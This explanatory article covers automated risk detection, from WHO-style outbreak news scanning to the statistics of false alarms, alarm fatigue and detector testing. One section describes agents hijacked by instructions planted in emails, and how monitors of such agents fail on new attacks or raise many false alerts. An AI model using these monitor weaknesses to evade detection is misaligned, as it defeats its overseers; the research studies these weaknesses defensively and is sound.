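# Using AI systems to detect emerging risks, including risks from AI itself

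## What automated risk detection is and how it is scored

Automated risk detection is the use of software to search large streams of text and measurements for early signs of danger. Health agencies apply it to news reports to find outbreaks. Government foresight teams apply it to research papers and patents to find developments that could matter later. Companies that build advanced AI models apply it to records of how people use those models. In most of these systems, the software narrows the material from more than anyone could read to an amount that a few people can. Those people, rather than the software, judge whether a danger is real and deserves a warning.

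### From news item to warning

*Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), a World Health Organization (WHO) manual for national agencies, gives "25 villagers died over the past week" as one example of a press report. The sentence mentions no disease or cause. Such a report might appear in a provincial newspaper, in a language that few people at the national agency read.

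A detection system first has to collect the page, so the newspaper must be among its sources. Systems can easily miss pages at this stage, and the omissions are hard to notice. BEACON, an outbreak-reporting service at Boston University, takes in web pages from HealthMap, a news-scanning database at Boston Children's Hospital. BEACON (2026) reported on its first anniversary that nearly half of what it publishes starts with contributions from analysts, partner organisations and members of the public. HealthMap might have found some of those items later, but without the human contributors BEACON would probably still publish much less, and its own records would not show what was missing.

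News scanning also depends on translation. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge studied news scanning for influenza in 24 countries (*Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, 2022). In 12 of them, the HealthMap system did not filter news in the country's official language, and it collected few reports there. WHO's news-scanning platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which 120 countries used by the end of 2025, now also transcribes and translates radio broadcasts, according to Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system*.

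A filter discards pages unrelated to an outbreak, such as a story about a football star with flu. In 2014 WHO suggested that trained secretaries could do this by reading newspapers and keeping anything doubtful. Software can do it in two passes. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) describes a first filter that is cheap to run and designed to keep every article that might discuss a given disaster or attack. GPT-3.5-turbo, a low-cost language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write it), is then used to check whether each remaining article discusses a recent event of that kind in the place concerned.

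One event produces many articles, so the system also groups duplicates. Ganser and colleagues removed 9,012 of 31,796 influenza items from HealthMap as duplicates. Grouping too broadly can merge separate outbreaks. *Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018* treated reports as one cluster if they concerned the same disease or syndrome in the same state within two days, so two unrelated fever outbreaks in a large state could be counted as one.

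The software then ranks the remaining items. *EpiGIS pro* describes a disease-mapping platform where a language model sorts articles into four levels of severity based on case counts and official declarations. A first report of an outbreak usually has few cases and no official declaration, so it will tend to rank low. Ranking doesn't delete the report, but analysts may miss it because they don't read the whole list.

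People review the highest-ranked items. WHO considers this the step that most affects whether a system detects anything early. Reviewers have to know the usual numbers, because a threefold rise in influenza may be the normal start of the season, while one case of a new disease may be serious. Someone then verifies the item by contacting the local health authority, going back to the newspaper that reported it or finding a second source. WHO calls an item a *signal* once it has passed the sorting as a possible risk, and an *event* once it has been verified. Staff assess how dangerous the event is and issue a warning if action is needed.

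The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency follows this routine with eight trained staff. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 99,945 items from EIOS between June and October 2023. Staff kept 2,844 as signals and 425 as events, and the agency shared information about 96 of those externally.

Each step after collection discards reports, so missing a real risk is harder to correct than passing a false alarm. A false alarm that gets through the filter can still be stopped by the ranking, the reader or the phone call before a warning goes out, but nobody at those steps sees a real risk that the filter discarded. Human reviewers can also discard a real risk. *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC* reports that staff at Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, close and discard signals that fail the sorting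 step. A growing outbreak keeps producing new articles, so wrongly discarding one report often delays detection by days rather than causing the outbreak to be missed. But a risk that appears in a single research paper or chatbot conversation may not appear again.

### What counts as an emerging risk

Health agencies call the work described above *event-based surveillance*, which means detecting outbreaks from unstructured reports such as news and social media. They call monitoring routine case counts from clinics and laboratories *indicator-based surveillance*. News matters because it is often the first source to report an outbreak. *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news* cites estimates that about 65% of first reports of outbreaks come from informal sources such as the press and the internet.

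In biosecurity surveillance, which covers natural outbreaks as well as deliberate attacks, an emerging risk is often a known disease in a new place. Dengue is not endemic in South Korea, but a mosquito that can carry it lives across the country, so Korean staff watch for dengue abroad and can search for it by name. An unknown pathogen has no name to search for. The first reports describe a "mysterious" illness, or fever and muscle pain, so the system has to detect an unusual combination of symptoms, place and victims. Brazil's *National Guidelines for Public Health Emergency Surveillance* tell staff to screen for both changes in the profile of a known disease and the possible appearance of an unknown one.

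Governments also scan for developments other than disease, including some that may not be harmful. The European Commission defines *horizon scanning* as a systematic search for early signs of potentially important developments, including matters at the margins of current thinking (reproduced in Cuhls, 2020, *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*). Cuhls distinguishes scanning, which only supplies information, from foresight as a whole, which also includes debating possible futures and preparing strategy. Much of the information that scanning supplies consists of *weak signals*, facts that people can reasonably interpret in several ways.

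*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) divides horizon scanning into five stages: setting the scope, choosing sources, monitoring them, judging what the signals mean, and reporting. Outbreak detection has verification in place of the judgment stage. An epidemiologist can call a hospital to ask whether the patients exist, but no similar check can establish whether a new laboratory technique will turn out to be dangerous.

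Monitoring AI itself involves looking both for events that may already have happened and for signs of future harm. When a developer searches usage records for people who misuse its models, the misuse either happened or it did not, as with an outbreak. Developers, governments and outside researchers also look for signs that models are acquiring dangerous abilities or behaving in unintended ways. The harm that worries them most in this second kind of monitoring has not yet occurred, so they have no past cases of it on which to train or test a detector.

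### Hits, misses and the list behind them

Scoring compares a system's alerts with what was really there. Imagine a system that reads 10,000 items, of which 100 concern a real risk.

| | Real risk | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 80 hits | 198 false alarms | 278 |
| **No alert** | 20 misses | 9,702 correct rejections | 9,722 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the share of real risks that the system finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision*, which they call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that point to real risks, here 80 of 278, or 29%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. A low false alarm rate does not guarantee high precision, though the two are easy to confuse. Harmless items so outnumber real risks here that flagging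 only 2% of them makes about seven in ten alerts false.

Hardly any working system can fill in all four cells. Counting correct rejections would require collecting and checking a mass of irrelevant material, which WHO regards as usually infeasible in event-based surveillance. Precision is easier to measure because it needs only a record of the alerts, but it can be rough. In the Korean figures, about 15% of signals became events. Only possible threats to South Korea counted as events, so genuine outbreaks of no concern to Koreans lowered the figure. Nobody knows how many real risks were among the 97,101 items that never became signals.

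Measuring recall requires a *reference list*, the set of events that the evaluator treats as real. An event missing from the list cannot count as a miss. Deciding what belongs on the list takes judgment. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that confirming an outbreak is a judgment that depends on the severity of the disease, past experience with it, and even the resources available to respond. In the study by Kim and colleagues, five events on WHO's information site did not qualify as events at the Korean agency. They would count as misses if the evaluator used WHO's list, but as correct rejections under the agency's standard.

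The evaluator also has to decide how close in time an alert must be to an event to count as detecting it. Ganser and colleagues compared sudden changes in the number of news reports from HealthMap and EIOS with influenza outbreaks identified from laboratory counts. The changes matched 175 of 238 outbreaks at some point, a recall of 74%. Counting only changes within two weeks of an outbreak's start reduced recall to 9% (22 outbreaks). They tested report counts alone, and an analyst who read the reports might do better. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, a Brazilian study, used a four-week window, so its recall is not comparable with either figure.

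*Timeliness* is how long before or after a reference date the system raises its alert, so it depends heavily on which date is chosen. Buehler and colleagues describe a chain that runs from exposure to the disease through symptoms, a trip to the pharmacy or doctor, the recording and transfer of data, the automated alert and the investigation, to the public health response. A system can be fast at one stage and slow overall. WHO separates the delay since the first case from the lead over official notification. For example, Korean staff detected diphtheria in Guinea on 4 September 2023, 38 days before WHO posted it, but WHO may have known before it published.

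Averages can also mislead. The Korean agency learned of eight events before WHO posted them, by about 20 days on average, but it learned of seven others from WHO's site, and the average leaves those out. Ganser and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the share of the outbreak still to come at the moment of detection, so that an undetected outbreak can count as zero.

### When nothing happens

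All of these measures require eventually knowing whether each warning was correct. Suppose a health agency warns that measles is about to reach a city, the city vaccinates, and no outbreak follows. The reference list has no matching outbreak, so the warning counts as a false alarm. The warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented the outbreak, but the record is the same in both cases. Agencies whose warnings prevent outbreaks therefore score lower on precision than equally accurate agencies that are ignored. Counting every quiet month after a warning as a success would not fix this, because a system that raised an alarm every week would then score very well.

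Evaluators can partly account for warnings that prevent harm by scoring the hazard instead of the harm. WHO's definition of an event includes any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, such as the contamination of a well before anyone falls ill. If an inspector tests the water and finds contamination, the warning was right even if the town then closes the well and nobody falls ill. To estimate how many people would otherwise have fallen ill, an evaluator needs a comparison, for instance with similar towns that received no warning or did nothing about it. Such towns are hard to find for rare events. A forecast that some technology will become dangerous may involve neither a hazard that can be tested yet nor a similar case for comparison.

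A lack of alarms is just as hard to interpret. Buehler and colleagues note that where terrorism is rare, a system for detecting attacks may exist mainly to reassure. But a lack of alarms should reassure officials only if the system has proved able to detect outbreaks of the kind and size they want to rule out.

The harm may also take years to appear. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid that wait by working backwards. They took 25 AI research topics that were well established in 2024, searched the literature of 2019 to 2023 for obscure research directions that later grew, and had two researchers check the candidates, which left 66 early signs. Then they asked AI systems to name those signs using only evidence from before 2024. The best system scored 10.1% on F1, which combines precision and recall. That is a poor result, but the list contains only directions that grew. If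 funders had dropped a line of research in 2021 because of a warning, it would not be on the list, and a system that named it would lose points.

### From keyword lists to agents

Early systems matched words, as PADI-web does when it monitors Google News for animal diseases. *ITEXT-BIO* describes how one set of its feeds searches for diseases by name, such as African swine fever, while another combines symptoms with host species to find illnesses that have no name yet. EpiSPIDER, another early system, described in *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, turned news text into database records and looked up the coordinates of the places mentioned. *Web-based infectious disease surveillance systems and public health perspectives* distinguishes news aggregators and automatic systems from moderated ones, in which human analysts process the reports.

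A keyword list misses terms that nobody thought to include, and it cannot distinguish an outbreak of violence from an outbreak of measles. Trained classifiers handle that ambiguity better. People label a collection of articles as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns which patterns of words go with each label. PADI-web uses such a classifier, and *Elaboration of a new framework for fine-grained epidemiological annotation* extends the labels to the themes of individual sentences. But a relevant report may score low if it resembles none of the labeled examples.

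The operator can question a language model in plain words. *EpiGIS pro* uses Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to extract the disease, place and number of cases from an article, with an instruction to take only explicit numbers and estimate nothing. BEACON has its own model, PandemIQ Llama, which its developers trained on epidemiological text in 31 languages. According to Kennedy (2026), *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code*, outbreak specialists verify a signal, editors select it, the model writes a first draft, and experts revise it. BEACON's language model also translates and prioritises the items that HealthMap scrapes from the web, according to Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*. Drafting is safer than prioritising because an expert revises every draft but may never see an item that the model ranks at the bottom.

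The newest stage is agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out a task over several steps. *ARIES* (2026) describes a group of agents with separate tasks that answer questions about outbreaks from current data. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* proposes agents as round-the-clock "digital epidemiologists" that would assess risks and recommend responses, with mandatory human oversight. The proposal is a concept without test results. One obstacle it lists is circular reporting, where a report comes back through a second channel and looks like confirmation. This could already happen in EIOS, which receives reports from HealthMap and, since November 2025, from BEACON, which also draws on HealthMap. An EIOS analyst can see the same newspaper story twice, once as HealthMap collected it and once as BEACON rewrote it, though BEACON's own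 checks may have added something to the second version.

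## Why rare risks produce many false alarms

In the earlier example of 10,000 items, most alerts were false even though one in a hundred items concerned a real risk. The dangers that worry governments and AI companies most are usually much rarer, and precision falls roughly in proportion to the share of items that concern a real risk.

### A million items, ten real risks

Suppose a system reads a million items a year, of which ten concern real risks. It flags nine of those ten (90% recall) and 1% of the 999,990 harmless items (a 1% false alarm rate), which comes to about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. An analyst who checked ten alerts every working day would need four years to get through one year's alerts.

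Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. Let b be the *base rate*, the share of all items that concern a real risk. Let r be recall and f the false alarm rate. The share of items that are both real and flagged is b × r, and the share that are harmless and flagged is (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

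precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the example, b is 0.00001, so the top of the fraction is 0.000009 while the false alarms add about 0.01 to the bottom. Precision is 0.09%. Better recall would hardly change this, because even perfect recall would find just one more risk. The false alarm rate matters far more, as the table shows with recall held at 90%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a year | Hits a year | Precision |
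|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.008% | about 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

To make one alert in ten real, the system can wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 12,000.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to show how good a detector has to be. Once the base rate is fixed, precision depends only on recall divided by the false alarm rate, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For a precision of at least p:

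r / f ≥ (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − b) / b)

For one alert in ten to be real, the ratio in the example must therefore be about 11,000. Pollanen writes about software that predicts which defendants will commit violence while awaiting trial, and he puts the ratio for current tools at 2 to 6. He also proves that rescaling a detector's scores without reordering the items leaves the ratio unchanged. Teaching a language model to state more realistic probabilities can be useful, but it won't by itself reduce false alarms at a given recall.

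Computer security ran into this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intruder's record and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep false alarms to one in 100,000 and still catch half of the intrusions.

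### The trade-off between recall and false alarms

Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which an item becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real risks but also flags more harmless items. Axelsson gives the example of a rule that anything with a large red nose is a clown, which finds all the clowns but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The curve starts where the system flags nothing and both rates are zero, and ends where it flags everything and both are 100%. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the start, reaching high recall while the false alarm rate is still low.

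Collier (2010), in *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?*, measured something close to this trade-off. He compared five methods for spotting a jump in news about a particular disease in a particular country, checking the results against ProMED-mail, an outbreak mailing list moderated by experts. The most sensitive method had a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 9%, while the most cautious had a recall of 72% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

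About half of the alerts in Collier's test were correct, a far higher share than one in 1,100. But he had mostly chosen diseases and countries with outbreaks in progress, and ProMED-mail posted about each pair of disease and country every 23 days on average. With the same methods, a much smaller share of alerts would be correct for a disease that appears once a decade.

Tests of AI detectors often include too many attacks to show how many false alerts the detectors would raise when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied software that reads an AI agent's activity log for signs that an attacker has taken control of it, for example by planting instructions in an email the agent reads. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test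 cases. One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, meaning it would score a random hijacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, this detector would still raise 12 false alerts for every true one.

The area under the curve hides this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use in practice. In the million-item example, only the part of the curve below a false alarm rate of about 0.01% is of much use, and few tests can measure that part. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.008% would raise less than one false alarm on average in a test on 10,000 harmless items, so a result of no false alarms would prove little.

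The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless items the system processes. In the same study, the detector's precision ranged from 4% to 12% when only the share of clean sessions that looked suspicious changed. A news scanner tuned in a quiet year may raise more false alarms in a year with many articles about vaccination campaigns.

### When an alert is worth checking

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what a check costs and what it might prevent. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C_F the cost of a needless check, and C_M the avoidable loss from a miss. Ignoring the alert costs p × C_M on average. Checking it costs (1 − p) × C_F on average, because the effort is wasted only when the item is harmless. Checking is the cheaper choice when

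p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose checking an alert takes $500 of an analyst's time. If a miss costs $4,500, an alert is worth checking only when its chance of being real exceeds about 11%. If a miss costs $5 million, a chance of one in 10,000 is enough, and the system with one real alert in 1,100 is well above that threshold. Checking all its alerts would cost about $5 million a year and prevent losses of $45 million. This is the argument for tolerating many false alarms when the possible harm is a pandemic or a large attack.

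The rule becomes impossible to follow when a miss is expensive enough. If a miss costs $1 billion, an item is worth checking when its chance of being a real risk is above one in two million. The 990,000 items that the system did not flag still contain one real risk, so each has a chance of about one in a million, and under the rule all of them should be checked too. No agency has the staff for that, so the number of available reviewers sets the limit, and the agency has to decide which items they should read first.

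C_M includes only the loss that a check could still prevent, so it is small if the warning would arrive too late or nobody could act on it, even when the disaster itself would be terrible. For a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, C_M is also largely a guess. When C_M is much larger than C_F, a tenfold error in that guess changes the required probability about tenfold.

Operators can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for security teams that find it too expensive to act on every signal but would make the detector useless by ignoring signals. Waiting works well for outbreaks, where a second and third article raise the probability that the first was right. It works less well when the only evidence is one research paper or when the harm grows quickly.

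### Alarm fatigue

The cost rule assumes that people check the five-thousandth alert as carefully as the first. But Axelsson expected a run of false alarms to "teach" a security officer to ignore every alarm, even when the officer had time to check them all. He mentions old advice among security specialists that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

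Some of the most direct measurements of needless alarms come from hospitals. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Only 13% of patient-monitor alarms in intensive care, and 1% on an ordinary ward, required action. The researchers also measured how quickly nurses outside the room responded to potentially critical alarms. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes when the patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes when it had produced 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so some of the delay may have occurred because nurses were busier on days with many alarms.

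*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a larger Swedish study, found a much smaller effect in 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds, and it took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow their response by one second. For less severe alarms, about five extra an hour had the same effect. One nurse nevertheless compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". The severe alarms have their own sound and staff must confirm them at the bedside, which may explain why extra alarms delayed the response to them so little. A monitoring team could similarly keep a small, separate queue for its most serious alerts, provided few false alarms get into it.

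Evidence on whether false alarms make the public less responsive to warnings is mixed. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that a county's actual share of false alarms predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they believed false alarms to be. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no link between the actual share of false alarms and protective action. Both studies are weak evidence about analysts who review dozens of alerts in a morning, because householders receive only a few warnings a year and their own lives are at stake.

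In security teams, alert fatigue affects the detection rules as well as the analysts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Analysts facing so many false alarms add exclusions, which stop a detection rule from raising alerts in a particular circumstance. For example, one rule raised an alert when someone deleted the scheduled tasks of Windows Defender, an antivirus program. Defender's own upgrades delete and recreate those tasks, so a maintainer made the rule ignore deletions by machine accounts. This was a sensible fix, but the rule included no date or condition for reviewing it.

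Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers of a public collection of such rules added exclusions 1,642 times over nine years and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 87% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a given method of attack. Each exclusion removes some false alarms but may create a blind spot, which an attacker can look for by reading the public rules.

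Because of these effects, reviewers can find fewer risks when the system is set to be more sensitive. Suppose the system in the example flags nine real risks along with 10,000 false alarms, and its tired reviewers recognise half of the real risks. They would find between four and five. If a stricter threshold flagged seven real risks and 500 false alarms, reviewers who recognised nine in ten of the real risks would find more than six. The harm from a needless check therefore includes the attention it takes from later alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests watching for this problem by tracking the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision.

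### What a second detector adds

If the agency mainly fears misses, it can add a second detector and investigate whatever either one flags. If it has too many false alarms, it can investigate only what both flag. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests*, a reference page for radiologists, describes the same choice for medical scans.

Take the first purpose, with two detectors that each miss 20% of real risks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same risk 20% of 20% of the time, or 4%. But some risks are hard for both. Let m be the share that each detector misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

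share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With a correlation of 0.5, both detectors miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of the items. With a correlation of 1, the second detector adds nothing because both miss exactly the same 20%.

Both systems can make the same errors because they collect the same newspapers, fail in the same languages or learned from the same examples, and AI models often share errors. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues make the general point in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the combined performance of medical tests used in sequence depends on how the tests are related among people with the same true disease status. To estimate how often both systems will miss a risk, an operator needs the correlation between their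 results on real risks. Agreement across all items can be high simply because almost every item is plainly harmless. But with only ten real risks a year, an operator has too few cases to tell a correlation of 0.5 from zero.

Investigating everything that either detector flags also adds false alarms. Two detectors like the one in the million-item example would produce nearly 20,000 between them if their false alarms were independent. Requiring both to agree would cut the false alarms to about 100, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Precision would be about 7%, close to the target of one in ten. These figures also assume independence. If the same misleading headlines triggered both detectors, so that their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, about 5,000 would remain.

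Combining more than two detectors doesn't always improve results either. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images had a false alarm rate 9.4 times as high as a single detector's. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

### Risks of a new kind

The detector's measured recall of 90% applies only to risks like those in the test. A classifier learns to recognise risks from labelled examples of past ones, and there are none for a new kind of risk. The classifier may still catch a new risk that resembles an old one, as a new respiratory virus resembles influenza in news reports.

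Abbasi and colleagues show that a detector's performance can fall sharply on new data. They trained several detectors on one collection of hijacked agents and tested them on another, which had mostly different tools and attacks built in a different way. None of the detectors did better than chance at ranking hijacked sessions above clean ones. One of the designs scored almost perfectly when the researchers both trained and tested it on the second collection, so that collection was not unusually hard.

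A language model with a general instruction did better. AlignmentCheck prompts the model to assess whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Without training on either collection, it reached an area under the curve of 0.930 on the second. But at a 2% attack rate, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would have been true. It did not need examples of each attack, but somebody had to know to check for hijacking.

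*Anomaly detection* avoids even that requirement. The system learns what is normal and flags departures from it. One of the methods Collier tested counts daily news reports about a disease in a country over a week, skips two days, and compares the next day's count with that week's average and day-to-day variation. After a week without reports, three in one day are enough for an alert. The method needs no examples of past outbreaks, although this version needs the name of the disease.

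However, unusual events are often harmless. Collier's system linked yellow fever to Senegal several times when there was no outbreak there, because articles about outbreaks elsewhere in Africa mentioned a WHO reference laboratory in Senegal. Another spike, for yellow fever in Brazil, came from a report that Guyana was buying vaccine from Brazil. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found similarly that security analysts attributed most of their false alarms to real but legitimate activity inside their own organisations. The detector had correctly detected the activity but lacked the information to identify it as legitimate.

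Dangerous events can also look normal. Collier's methods did poorly on the 2009 influenza pandemic in the United States, partly because they counted reports for the whole country, so the first case in a new state barely changed a total that was already high. A danger already present when a system learns its baseline will count as normal, and one that grows slowly can raise the baseline.

Axelsson notes that researchers in the 1980s were already proposing to combine anomaly detection with rules for known attacks. The two methods should miss different things, so their misses should be less correlated in the joint-miss formula than those of two classifiers trained on the same past cases. But the anomaly detector's alerts take longer to check. A reviewer can compare a suspected measles outbreak with earlier ones, but has to work out what the danger might be when an alert shows only that something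 is unusual.

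## Tests on documents with known answers

Recall is easiest to measure on documents that people have already sorted. The evaluator hides the labels, runs the system and compares its choices with the labels. Because somebody has read every document, the evaluator can count hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. Operators of working systems hardly ever count correct rejections.

### Ranking documents for a horizon scan

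The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University scans news, patents, trial registries and funding announcements for new medical technologies. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe two tools they built for this work.

SCANAR sends a list of queries to Google News, fetches up to 100 articles for each and merges the duplicates. It sorts the articles by Google's ranking and, when rankings are equal, puts those returned by several queries first. An unusual article that matches only one query therefore tends to start lower in the list.

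AIDOC ranks the documents that an analyst has to read. The analyst starts by marking a few relevant ones. SPECTER, a neural network trained on scientific text, converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AIDOC then compares the unread documents with up to ten of the relevant ones and moves the most similar to the top. The analyst reads some of those, marks any that are relevant and runs the ranking again.

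A second version adds a conventional classifier, and a third also uses a language model. The third version adds one point to the score of every document that the language model labels as relevant. Similarity scores run from 0 to 1, so this point outweighs any difference in similarity. Schmidt and colleagues tried two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini from 2024 and GPT-5 mini from 2025.

The tests of AIDOC used 12 collections from the Observatory's finished scans and four from published reviews in environmental toxicology. The software received between one and five relevant documents and ranked the rest. It did this 15 times per collection, with the documents shuffled. The tests covered only the ranking, so an article that SCANAR never retrieved could not count as a miss.

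Such a ranking is usually scored by how much reading it saves. Someone who reads 1,000 documents in random order will have found about 95% of the relevant ones after 950. If they reach 95% after only 400 in ranked order, the ranking has saved them from reading 550 documents, a score of 55%.

Schmidt and colleagues estimate that the theoretical saving at 95% recall is 62% without a language model and 65% with one. Those figures look optimistic, since the average scores across all 16 collections were 42% for the basic ranking and 50% with a language model. Results varied widely. In a list of 1,727 clinical trials, 143 of which analysts had marked as relevant to a scan of AI technologies, the version with a language model scored 76%. To find 95% of the relevant trials, an analyst would have read about 330 entries, of which roughly 41% would have been relevant, compared with 8% of the whole list.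 In a list of 280 trials of medicines, the ranking did no better than chance. AIDOC had only the titles, whereas the analysts had looked up information on rare diseases elsewhere.

In a real scan, nobody knows how many relevant documents remain unread, so analysts can't tell when recall has reached 95%. Schmidt and colleagues therefore added a statistical rule that uses the order in which relevant and irrelevant documents have appeared to estimate when it is safe to stop reading. With this rule, the share of documents analysts could leave unread fell to 20%. Looser settings raised that share to as much as 32%, but recall then missed the target in some runs, falling as low as 93%.

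On the four toxicology collections, the version with a language model averaged 81.2%, barely more than the 80.7% of a classifier published in 2016. But AIDOC needed only one relevant document to start from, compared with 15 for the older classifier. This is an advantage at the start of a scan, when an analyst may not have 15.

### Rejecting documents outright

AIDOC ranks every document, whereas a filter removes some. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two filters on 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. A committee had chosen 323 of them for expert review. One filter looked for keywords that people had selected to match the programme's priorities. The other asked an unnamed language model whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes.

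The keyword filter kept 255 of the 323 proposals the committee had chosen, a recall of 79%, with a precision of 69%. The language model kept only 148, a recall of 46%, with a precision of 61%.

The language model had both lower recall and lower precision than the keyword filter. Strictness alone does not explain this, because a stricter filter usually gains precision as it loses recall. The language model's recall was 3.0 times its false alarm rate, compared with 4.4 times for the keyword filter. The test also favoured both filters, because the committee wanted a third of the proposals, which is an unusually high share. If it had wanted only 1%, about 4% of the keyword filter's selections and 3% of the language model's would have been correct.

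This is weak evidence against language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues added fixed rules that rejected proposals containing phrases outside the programme's scope, which may have caused some of the exclusions. They also do not report testing the keywords on a separate set of proposals, and a list written for one programme may do worse on another. But the study is a good reason not to delete documents based on a single yes-or-no answer from a language model. The instructions Schmidt and colleagues suggest for AIDOC are safer because they tell the model to answer yes when a document is unclear, and a mistaken no only moves the document down the list.

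### Extracting facts from outbreak reports

Once a system finds a relevant article, it has to work out what happened, where, and to how many people or animals. Errors at this stage can misplace an outbreak or make it look smaller than it is.

In *PandemIQ Llama*, Yang, Talaei and colleagues tested the model behind the BEACON outbreak service. They started from Llama 3.1, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, and continued its training on 508,924 documents about infectious disease. Their main test used 1,508 outbreak reports with 30 questions each, such as which disease caused the outbreak and whether health workers were among the victims. PandemIQ Llama answered 86% correctly, compared with 79% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

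The comparison favours PandemIQ Llama, because Yang and colleagues also trained it on this task, while GPT-4o received only instructions. The ordinary Llama 3.1 with the same task training scored 77%, so the extra training on texts about disease added about nine percentage points. The wording of the instructions made an even bigger difference for GPT-4o, which scored only 65% when given the questions without added guidance.

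PandemIQ Llama was much weaker at coding locations. Three of the 30 questions asked for the standard codes of the country, state and city, and it answered 56% of these correctly, about the same as GPT-4o (55%). It named the city correctly 83% of the time, so much of the difficulty was in converting names to codes. Looking up the codes in a geographical database might fix that more easily than further training. The test contained only outbreak reports, so it measured how well the model reads a report that somebody has already found, and can't be used to estimate its recall or precision in finding reports.

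The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has run similar tests on reports labelled by disease experts. Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025), in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, had three open language models from 2023 and 2024 each extract the disease, country, date and number of cases, and then took the majority answer. On 171 reports, the combination found 99% of the disease names but only 59% of the case counts. The best single model also found 59% of the counts, so voting raised precision but not recall. Because each model found only a little over half of the counts, a majority vote would have found only about 60% even if the models' errors had been independent.

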